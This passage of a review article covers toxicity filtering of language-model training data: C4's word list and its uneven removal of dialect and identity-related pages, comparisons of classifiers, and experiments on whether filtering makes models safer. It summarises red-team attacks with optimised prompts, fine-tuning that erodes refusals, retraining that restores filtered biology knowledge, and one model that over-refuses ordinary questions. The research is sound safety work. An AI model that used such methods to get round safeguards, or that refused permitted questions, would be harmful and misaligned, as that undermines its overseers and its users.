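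Anyone with the uncensored usernames could search OpenWebText for them in a few seconds. A match in the abusive log would show that the same people took part in it. To show that GPT-2 learned from that log, OpenAI would also have to find it in WebText, which the company has never released.

### Little research on memorised toxic text

Hardly any research from 2025 or 2026 measures how much toxic text models have memorised. *Hubble* inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into its training data, but no abuse. The older paper on attacking GPT-2 sorted the 604 memorised samples it found into categories such as news (109), forum and wiki entries (53) and advertising (45). Five samples were pornographic, often lists of performers, but there was no category for hate or harassment. Some of the forum entries may have been abusive, but nobody reported how many.

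*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested whether models recognise sentences with queer slang that people had posted online. In a multiple-choice quiz, each model had to pick the original sentence from among versions with some words changed. Based on the answers, the estimated share of sentences memorised was 0% for Qwen3-32B, 11% to 17% for two Llama models, and 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

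Word lists often flag queer slang, although it isn't toxic. The quiz also tests recognition, and a good model may sometimes pick the original because it sounds more natural than the altered versions. The results suggest models can differ widely in how much informal online writing they have memorised, but they don't show how often models memorise abusive text.

Researchers could measure that rate with existing tools, since The Pile and the GPT-Neo models are public. A team could search The Pile for abusive passages, have people check the matches, and pair each passage with a harmless one of similar length, predictability and number of copies. If the models completed more of the abusive passages than of the harmless ones, that would be evidence that they memorise abuse more readily than other text.

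## Who and what disappears when matching text is deleted?

C4's builders deleted every page that contained even one entry from the Shutterstock list, so a 5,000-word guide to women's health could be deleted for using the word "sex" once. The rule removed about 30 million pages, just under 8% of those that had passed the other filters. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, this cut C4 from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The share of text lost was larger than the share of pages because the deleted pages averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones 427.

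The rule also changed how T5, the model trained on C4, splits words. T5's vocabulary came from the filtered text, which no longer contained "sex", so T5 can split the word into "s" and "ex".

### The pages that C4 lost

To find out what the list had removed, the researchers had a program sort 100,000 randomly chosen deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. The program gives more weight to words that are frequent on a page and rare elsewhere, then groups pages with similar weights. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, religion, law, politics, gaming or infant care.

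The remaining 69% weren't all harmless. Some groups consisted of hate speech, and because the method sorts pages by their words and not their tone, a racist rant about an election could easily end up in a politics group. But if the sample is typical, roughly 21 million of the deleted pages were mainly about something other than sex, even though most of the list's entries are sexual.

The researchers also checked whether the list affected some groups of people more than others. They wrote 22 regular expressions for words that describe identity, such as `lesbians?`, `muslims?` and `wom[ae]n`, and measured how strongly each was associated with deletion. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

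PMI = log [ *P*(word and deletion) / (*P*(word) × *P*(deletion)) ]

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 pages, the list deletes 8,000 of them, and 1,000 pages contain the word "bisexual". If deletion were unrelated to the word, we would expect the list to delete 8% of those 1,000 pages, or 80. If it deletes 400, five times as many, the PMI is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a negative PMI means fewer deletions than expected.

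Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest PMI, above words for race and ethnicity. Part of this difference may come from ambiguous words. The pattern `blacks?` also matches "black shoes" and "black coffee", and pages about shoes are unlikely to contain words on the list.

The researchers read 50 deleted pages that mention "lesbian" and 50 that mention "gay", because PMI can't distinguish a pornographic page from a court ruling on same-sex marriage. They judged 22% of the first set and 36% of the second to be harmless. Several of the deleted pages were about marriage or dating. C4's builders would therefore probably have wanted most of the deletions in these samples. The samples are small, though, so the true shares of harmless pages could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

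### Whose English the list removed

The C4 study found that the word list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest.

These classes come from a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, using the tweets' locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how well a text fits each of four varieties of English, and the C4 researchers gave each page the label with the highest probability. They chose this method because they considered guessing the identity of each page's author infeasible and ethically doubtful.

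The model may label web pages badly because they are usually longer and more formal than tweets. It also classes a page by its language, so an article in standard English by a Black journalist will probably count as White-aligned. The removal rates are therefore weak evidence about Black authors in general.

The labels and the deletions may also depend on the same words. The Shutterstock list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. A model trained on tweets could easily treat this word as evidence of African American English, so the same word would cause a page to be both labelled as the dialect and deleted. Masking the listed words before running the dialect model would test for this. If the gap shrank a lot, the 42% would mostly reflect a few words. A model that has to understand those words in friendly conversation would still lose useful examples,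 but the result would not show that the filter removes the dialect as a whole.

A high removal rate can also apply to few pages. Only 0.07% of the finished corpus, or about 255,000 pages, is classified as African American English. A removal rate of 42% implies that there were about 440,000 such pages before the list was applied, or 0.11% of the corpus. Earlier filtering may have contributed to this low share. C4 kept a page only if a language detector assigned a probability of at least 99% to its being English, a much stricter threshold than FineWeb's 65%, and a detector may assign lower probabilities to nonstandard English. Alternatively, the dialect model may fail to recognise the dialect on web pages.

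### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, extended the question from one list to several kinds of filter. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their training data, and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT |
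| Document seeding | Choose pages by a signal such as votes on Reddit | OpenWebText |
| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble trusted text | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Delete text that a trained model scores as toxic | Dolma |
| Rules | Delete text that matches a word list or other rule | C4 |
| Address blocklist | Delete pages from listed websites | RefinedWeb |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sources or label examples | BLOOM |
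| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini |

The pair found no mention of such a strategy for ten more models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that recent reports tend to be vaguer than older ones. For example, Google's report on its Gemma models mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful text but gives hardly any detail.

They then tested seven filters on the same pages:

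1. They took five samples from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages.
2. A program found the names of people and matched them with entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. This gave the gender and origin of each person.
3. They applied each filter and counted how many mentions of people disappeared.

The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. An average sample had 128,000 mentions. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

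| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (used for The Pile) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
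| Quality filter, OpenWebText as model | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and classifiers were applied to single sentences and the quality filters to whole pages, which probably explains part of the large difference in their results. The Shutterstock figures would also be higher under C4's rule, which deletes the whole page.

In Stranisci and Hardmeier's table, three of the five filters clearly removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and the Shutterstock list removed them nearly twice as often. The other two filters are exceptions to the paper's conclusion that word lists and classifiers always remove mentions of women at a higher rate. The Hatebase list removed 0.6% of mentions of post-colonial men and 0.5% of mentions of Western women, and Perspective's rates were almost identical for all four groups.

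Across the whole corpus, deleting text that matches the Shutterstock list lowers women's share of mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. This drop is far smaller than the shortage of women already present in the crawl. The OpenWebText quality filter has a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share to 24.7%.

The occupations of the people in the deleted sentences help explain the gap. The men's occupations, such as actor, writer and politician, are much the same as in the unfiltered text. For Western women, the most common occupation is pornographic actor, which isn't among their five most common overall. Much of the gap may therefore come from deleting pornography, which the pair accept isn't necessarily bad. The method covers only people with a Wikipedia page, so it can't show what happens to text about everyone else.

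### Odd triggers and surviving abuse

The five most common matches from the Hatebase list were "slave", "blacks", a slur for lesbians, "of white" and "married to". The last two are harmless in most sentences, and "married to" is a poor search term for a study of famous people because it is so common in their biographies. These phrases are probably on the list because other researchers had revised it using tweets labelled as hate speech, in which harmless phrases can also be common.

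The top five Shutterstock matches were "sex", "porn", "ass", "nude" and "dick". A search that ignores capitals can't distinguish "dick" from the name Dick, and the test covered only text that names a person, so some of the matches for that word may be names.

The classifiers also flagged different sentences for deletion. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check caught 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that Dolma's classifier flagged. Profanity-check and Dolma's classifier would therefore delete largely different sets of sentences.

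Quality filters can't replace any of these. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a word list or classifier had flagged. (The last figure comes from the paper's table; its text gives 93.5%.) The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones, which increased the flagged share of sentences by about a quarter. Many of the flags are surely wrong, as with "married to", so these results don't prove that the text became more toxic. But they give no reason to expect that a filter for good writing will also remove abuse.

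### Other ways to act on a match

A corpus builder can remove individual sentences instead of deleting a whole page over one word. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise explicit text, on a public set of labelled comments. They then removed every web sentence that scored above a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.4, the filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. At 0.0004, which was meant to catch even slightly toxic sentences, they removed between 29% and 35%. Small test models generally did better on ordinary language tasks with the stricter setting, but the team chose 0.4 because they needed two to three trillion tokens after filtering.

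They needed the looser setting because their filters overlapped very little. Two sets of rules about the form of a text marked 15% and 23% of it for removal. If filters overlap only by chance, these rules and a toxicity filter that removes 7% leave about 61% of the text. With a toxicity filter that removes 32%, only about 45% is left. What counted as too toxic for Dolma thus depended partly on how much text other filters had already used up. (Dolma also includes a copy of C4, so the pages that C4 lost to the Shutterstock list are missing from that part too.)

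Another option is to adjust the word list. mC4, the multilingual version of C4, also uses lists of bad words, but Google's published code exempts a few entries in Japanese and Chinese. One is the Chinese character 性, which can mean "sex" but also works like the English ending "-ity" and appears in the words for "possibility" and "importance". Exemptions like this save many harmless pages, but somebody who reads the language has to notice the problem first, and the filter can no longer use the exempted word to catch pages where its meaning is sexual.

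*From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for mobile phones, instead sets a threshold on the share of bad words, using the German and English versions of C4's list.

A blocklist of web addresses filters pages without examining their text, so it removes harmless pages on listed sites and misses harmful pages on all others. Soldaini and colleagues applied the same idea to Reddit, excluding 26,123 communities that were banned or mostly for adults. They listed any community in which more than 10% of posts had an adult label, so up to nine in ten posts in an excluded community may have been harmless.

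Some dataset builders look for bad words in a page's web address. *FLUX* (2026) does this with three lists. A word on the strict list counts only if it stands alone between separators such as hyphens. A word on the hard list counts anywhere, and words on the soft list count only if two of them occur in the same address. If "adult" were on the soft list, the filter would delete a page with "adult-education" in its address only if the address also contained another listed word. In a test on 10,000 files from Common Crawl, each list removed between 0.01% and 0.06% of the tokens. The lists delete little harmless text but also find little unwanted text, at least after a blocklist of whole sites has removed the obvious cases.

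The most cautious choice is to label matches and delete nothing, as in RedPajama's second version. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Llama 3 also detected toxic text without removing it and used the labels later. But everyone who downloads a corpus labelled this way also gets the toxic text and has to decide what to do with it.

A team can read some of the text its rule would delete before making the deletion final. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, used a classifier to score pages from 0 to 5, with gambling and pornography scoring 0. The team first planned to keep only pages that scored at least 3, but when they looked at the pages that scored 2, they found that most were genuine news, recipes and articles. Words that seemed to indicate spam were mostly false matches, such as "bet" inside "betondan" ("from concrete"). The team lowered the threshold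 and kept these pages.

### The case for a crude list

A word list has advantages over most of the alternatives. It is cheap, at about $31 for all of C4. Two teams that apply the same list with the same matching rules get the same result, even years apart, whereas Perspective's scores changed from one version to the next. Anyone can also read the list and see exactly why a page was deleted. Because Google had published the rules and the list, the researchers in the C4 study could rebuild the corpus without the last step and compare the two versions, a comparison that nobody outside Google can make for Gemma.

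*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* nevertheless recommends against using blocklists to build a corpus from web text. It argues that a word's meaning depends on who says it and to whom, that hateful text often contains no listed word, and that the losses fall mainly on people who are already disadvantaged. The first two points apply to any list, but the third is weaker because it relies partly on the dialect labels.

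A published list is just as easy to run and inspect if a team uses it to label pages, or to choose pages for a classifier or a person to check, instead of deleting them. The C4 evidence counts mainly against deleting a whole page because of one match. Storage is hardly an obstacle to keeping the deleted pages in a separate version, since C4 takes up 305 GB with the list applied and 380 GB without it.

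### What recent corpora do

Corpora from 2025 and 2026 seem to rarely use C4's rule of deleting any page that contains even one listed word. FineWeb-2 starts from pages that had already passed FineWeb's blocklist of adult sites, so that filter affects every language in the corpus, along with any gaps in the blocklist's coverage outside English.

The training data for the Apertus models comes partly from FineWeb-2 and was also filtered with toxicity classifiers for nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish. According to *Apertus* (2025), the team scored each page and deleted the highest-scoring 5% in each language. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much of a language's text is toxic. If 2% of the pages in a language are toxic, even a perfect classifier would delete three harmless pages for every two toxic ones. If 8% are toxic, at least three in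 eight toxic pages would stay.

The classifiers may also be biased against reports of violence. Their training data came mostly from Arnett and colleagues' collection of old books and newspapers, in which Llama 3.1 had tended to overrate the toxicity of descriptions of violent events. Because high scores were rare, the Apertus team counted every passage with a total score above zero as toxic. A classifier trained this way could easily rank a war report among the most toxic 5%.

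The filter covered only part of the corpus. The team exempted computer code, mathematics and two English collections of educational pages, reasoning that other filters had already narrowed these down. In the first stage of training, all the general English web text came from one of the exempt collections, so the English toxicity filter had no effect on it. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results give some reason to doubt that a quality filter makes a toxicity filter unnecessary, though they didn't test a filter for educational pages. For languages outside the 20 with the most text, the team used FineWeb-2 as it was, because these languages had too little text to spare.

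*Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps the same toxicity filters for text. One of the exempt collections, DCLM-Edu, now supplies 47.5% of the text in the first two stages. If the exemption still holds, nearly half of that text gets no toxicity filter. The new models also learn from images and audio, and for these the team mostly relied on whatever filtering each dataset's publishers had done.

Dolma has moved away from toxicity classifiers for web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the latest version, Dolma 3, which starts with 252.6 billion pages from Common Crawl. A filter for adult and spam addresses removes 0.9% of them, while the rules about length remove 40%. After further rules and deduplication, 9.7 billion pages remain, and a classifier sorts these into 24 topics, one of which is "Adult Content". The team sets the share of each topic, including "Adult Content", by training many small models on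 different mixtures and predicting which mixture will do best on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. Within each topic, it drops the pages with the lowest quality scores and repeats the best ones up to seven times.

Only about a third of the 9.7 billion pages contribute to the final training mixture. This selection removes a far larger share of pages than C4's word list did, and nobody can trace the removal of a particular page to a word. It favours science and software because those subjects help with the tests. A forum where people chat in dialect could lose most of its pages even if it contained no offensive words.

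## Does removing toxic text make a model safer?

The answer depends on what "safer" means. Models trained on filtered text usually write less abuse when they continue someone else's sentence, but they tend to be worse at recognising abuse. In one experiment, a model trained only on safe text became more willing to help with harmful requests. Filtering seems to work best at keeping specialised technical knowledge out of a model.

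A proper test of whether removing toxic text makes a model safer trains the same kind of model at least twice, with and without the filter. Comparing existing models can't answer the question, because one model may swear less than another due to its size, the rest of its training data or what its developer did after pretraining. Repeated training is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the largest have 6.9 billion.

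### The first experiments

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model to catch hateful text that word lists miss:

1. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 GB of web text.
2. They wrote short "trigger phrases" that sum up the views they wanted to remove, such as a typical white supremacist claim.
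3. They added each phrase to the opening of every document, and the model calculated how likely the phrase was to come next.
4. They removed a document if any phrase had a log-likelihood above −4.

After a rant about race, a racist slogan is a fairly likely next sentence. After a pancake recipe it isn't.

The method removed 3.7% of the corpus on top of what a word list had removed, but it was imprecise. Eleven colleagues read samples and judged 83% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmless and 9.4% to be harmful, compared with 0.7% harmful among the other documents.

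The team then trained models with 355 million parameters on the unfiltered text, on text filtered with the word list, and on text filtered with both methods. Each model continued prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Perspective API scored 5,000 of the continuations. The model trained on text filtered with both methods had the lowest maximum toxicity. It predicted ordinary text better than the model trained with the word list alone, but worse than the unfiltered model. In a separate comparison of two models with 128 million parameters, filtering with the word list reduced the share of passages whose last word the model guessed correctly from 49.0% to 46.2%. The gap hardly changed when the team left out test passages that contained listed words.

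Training an existing model further on non-toxic text takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Gehman and colleagues found that this further training made a model less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that it could still do so when prompted.

Two other papers from 2021 examined which groups detoxification harms. Albert Xu and colleagues, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, altered GPT-2 after pretraining. Johannes Welbl and colleagues, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also trained models on filtered text. Both teams found that lowering toxicity scores made models worse at handling text in minority dialects and text about minority groups. We would expect this if filters remove such text at a higher rate, as C4's word list did.

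The largest of the early studies is by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile, using a copy of C4 to which nobody had applied the word list. For the toxicity filters, they scored each document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. These are the results for C4 on a large set of question-answering tests, relative to the unfiltered model:

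| Documents removed | Text left | Average change in score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.7 |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on text from which the least toxic documents had been removed.

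The models may have done worse on the question-answering tests partly because they had less text to learn from. But this can't be the whole explanation, since a quality filter that removed 27% of C4 raised the average score by 1.2%.

That quality filter kept documents resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It also made the models better at recognising toxicity, but they generated more toxic text. One possible reason is that toxic documents in these corpora had higher quality scores than other documents. Novels, for example, contain well-edited sentences but also swearing and sex. This explanation is incomplete, because removing the highest-quality documents also increased toxic generation.

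### Adding abuse on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to training data instead of removing it. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

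They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was to prompt the models for respectful output. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The last method was steering. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the team found the direction in which these numbers differ between toxic and harmless text. Steering shifts the numbers away from toxic text while the model is writing.

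The table gives the toxicity of the output on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Perspective. Toxigen is a set of prompts about minority groups.

| Method | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
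| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic when none of these methods was used, but less toxic when any of them was. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text and was less effective with larger shares.

Li and colleagues explain this by what they call entanglement. If *vᵢ* is the unit-length direction for concept *i*, its entanglement is the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| for any other concept *j*. A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, while 1 means it lies on the same line as another, so steering along it affects both concepts. If a model used almost the same direction for "abusive" and "informal", steering it away from abuse would also make it more formal. In a toy model, a rare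 kind of data became less entangled as more of it was added. In the real models, simple classifiers that read the models' internal values were about one percentage point better at recognising toxic text when the training data included 25% 4chan text. This average gain is small, but more parts of the model also recognised toxicity especially well, and steering acts on those parts.

The steering results look better than they are, because steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by loss (lower is better). With strong steering, the loss was 2.88 for the model trained without 4chan text and 3.23 for the model trained with it. A fairer comparison is between the first model with strong steering and the second with medium steering, which had a loss of 2.85. In that comparison, the model trained with 4chan text was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but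 slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are more convincing, because the losses were almost equal (2.71 and 2.73) and toxicity fell on both tests.

The team also attacked the models with prompts that an algorithm had optimised to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% for the one trained with it. This gap could easily be due to chance.

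The paper's claim to give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data is too strong. The experiment added abuse to C4, which is already heavily filtered, so it didn't test the effect of removing abuse from an ordinary crawl. A share of 10% is also well above most estimates for web text. The models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

### Training only on safe text

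Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested removal more directly, with models of 1.7 billion parameters and a corpus made up mostly of educational web pages, mathematics and code. Automatic classifiers rated each text from 0 (safe) to 5. The team trained one model on everything and another only on texts rated 0. For further models, they added new text based on the harmful pages:

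- **Rewritten pages.** A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 to explain what was harmful about them. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
- **Refusals.** Pages rated 4 or 5 became conversations in which somebody asks for something harmful and the assistant politely declines.
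- **Moral lessons.** The refusals became articles on why such requests are harmful.

All the models then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, they complied with almost no harmful requests. The team next trained them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety but are known to weaken refusals, and tested them again:

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
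|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only texts rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| With rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% fits this, but it is small, and another pair of training runs might give a different gap. The larger improvement from adding text supports teaching a model about harmful material, which is different from leaving the original abuse in the corpus.

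The team also tested keeping harmful text in the training data but labelling it. They inserted a warning token at random places in unsafe pages, so that the model learned to predict it in such text. As the model writes, a program keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the warning token is to come next in each, and discards the half most likely to produce it. Together with the other measures, this reduced the success rate to about 8%. When the team introduced the token only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

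Many of the same researchers ran a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, this time on 600 billion tokens, and introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe before instruction training, and the models that received the new material after 20% or 60% were the safest. The result shows that removing harmful text is worse than rewriting it, but not that removing it is worse than leaving it in, because none of the four main versions used unfiltered text.

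*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that read either safety-related text or ordinary web text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then received identical further training. On one test of harmful requests, refusals eroded less in the models that read safety text, with an erosion score of 35.7 compared with 51.2 for web text. A single pass over 219 million tokens of safety text had about the same effect.

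As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on toxic text with much larger models.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

For *Deep Ignorance*, the largest filtering experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a public set of research documents and test questions as a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

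The filter starts with a word list. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 of the research documents, and the program marks any training document that contains at least two of them. It marked about 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus. The strict version of the filter deletes every marked document. In the other version, a small classifier reads the marked documents from the last 50 billion tokens of training and decides which to delete. It kept almost half of them. The classifier can check documents carefully because the word list has already cleared more than 90% of the corpus. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

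The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer choices, and the team saw no loss of general ability. The team then trained the models further on the missing material, as an attacker who downloaded them could. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

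The filtered models still did well on questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

The strict version of this filter deletes about the same share of documents as C4's word list did. It works because virology has technical terms that few people use in other contexts. Abuse has no such distinctive vocabulary. For example, a model needs every word in "You're a waste of space" for other purposes.

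Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give a similar explanation for their results. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For some models, they removed documents that a classifier judged to be medical. For others, they kept the documents but hid the medical tokens. At the largest size, the model trained without the medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Hiding tokens was far more effective, reducing the equivalent computation to less than 1/7,000.

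Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse noticeably more of the other questions. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. They think this is easy because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It couldn't recognise insults this way, because it would have seen the words in other contexts.

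The model trained without medical documents did much worse, refusing other questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtering method may therefore matter as much as the choice of text to filter.

Filtered knowledge can also come back quickly. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Training that actively made the model worse at medical text raised this to 2.09 million tokens. This is compatible with the biology result because the two papers measured different things, and a model may quickly pick up the style of medical articles without learning the facts in them. But the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* can't be used to estimate how much further training filtering withstands in general.

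### Remove it or keep some of it?

The argument for removing toxic text is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and easily undo refusals added at the end of training. Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder to add. The argument for keeping some toxic text is that a model must learn what abuse looks like to recognise it, and that a developer can suppress abuse more precisely if the model represents it clearly.

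O'Brien and colleagues suggest that one argument applies to knowledge and the other to propensities. Knowledge is precise and comes from a few documents, while a model can show a propensity, such as a tendency to insult people, without any special information. They think filtering can build lasting safeguards against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted propensities. To check this, they tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that a filtered model was not consistently more resistant to retraining than unfiltered ones.

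This explains most of the evidence, and the difference in cost to an attacker supports the same conclusion. Restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology takes good documents on the subject, and the public set of research documents and tests that the team used as a stand-in cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker who only wants the model to be abusive can copy as many 4chan posts as he likes.

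But the two arguments still conflict in some cases. The methods that worked for Li and colleagues depend on the developer's control of the model. Someone who downloads it can leave out the steering, which raises its Toxigen score from 41.4 to 49.5. The warning token also gives no protection if the user generates text in the ordinary way. Keeping some abusive text in the training data is more attractive for a model that stays on a company's servers.

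Some text fits both categories. A harassing post that includes the victim's address combines an insult with a precise fact, and a developer could mask the address and keep the insult. Mendu and colleagues found an article about hiding vomiting on a soundproofing website. It gives instructions in everyday words, so a list of technical terms would miss it. Even without this article, the model might work out much of the advice from harmless pages.

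A developer could therefore remove specialised instructions for causing harm and keep some abusive text, either labelled or rewritten. None of these experiments tested that combination. The approach also reduces ordinary performance, though this may change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computation and limited data, models did best with no filter at all. That paper is about quality filters and has little bearing on safety, but it suggests that a filter that helps a small model could make a large one worse.

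### Why the number of matches doesn't predict toxic output

The experiments give several reasons to doubt that deleting half the matches would halve a model's toxic output, even if every match is correct. A search of the corpus may therefore not be enough to predict how a model behaves.

One reason is that output depends heavily on the prompt. Mendu and colleagues measured this with a test called HAVOC. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages and cut each one at the point where a continuation was most likely to be harmful. Six models without instruction training, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then continued the snippets. They came from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral. GPT-4o judged the results with the same definitions that the team had used for web pages. Averaged over the models, 26.7% of the results were toxic:

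| Opening of the snippet | Toxic results |
|---|---|
| Safe | 9.6% |
| Safe or topical | 12.3% |
| Toxic | 76.2% |

The same models, with the same training data, were thus about eight times as likely to produce a toxic result after a toxic opening as after a safe one. The real difference is probably smaller, because GPT-4o judged toxic openings together with their continuations, so a harmless continuation could still count as toxic. Toxic openings seem to make up about a quarter of the test, and if so, they account for roughly two-thirds of the toxic results. The 26.7% figure also doesn't show how the models behave in everyday use, because the team chose the snippets to provoke harmful text.

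HAVOC was used to test six existing models, none of which had an otherwise identical version trained on cleaner text, so the results aren't evidence for or against filtering. Mendu and colleagues plan to train such versions in future work.

Another reason is that a model learns from the text that doesn't match, too. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, removing Wikipedia from The Pile raised the score for toxic generation by 4.2%, while removing books lowered it by 6.2%. Wikipedia made up only about 2% of the corpus, so removing it could have raised the share of toxic text by at most about 2% in relative terms. Yet the score on non-toxic prompts rose by 9%, from 45.4 to 49.4. Chance may explain part of this, because they trained only one model on each version of the corpus. But a model may also learn from Wikipedia how to continue a sentence on a sensitive subject in a neutral tone,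 which a search for toxic text would not measure.

Toxic output also doesn't rise in proportion to toxic input. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of C4 is toxic. If that is right, and we treat all 4chan text as toxic, a mix of C4 and 10% 4chan text is almost six times as toxic as C4 alone. The model trained on this mix scored only a fifth higher on Toxigen than the model trained without 4chan text, and after DPO it scored lower.

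*Safety Pretraining* includes a count of matches that shows the same problem. The team used infini-gram to look up harmful phrases in different parts of its corpus. The phrases were rarer in texts with safer ratings and in harmful pages after they were rewritten. Judged by such a search, training only on safe texts and adding rewritten pages would both look like improvements. But training only on safe texts raised the success rate of harmful requests to 43.8%, while adding rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6%.

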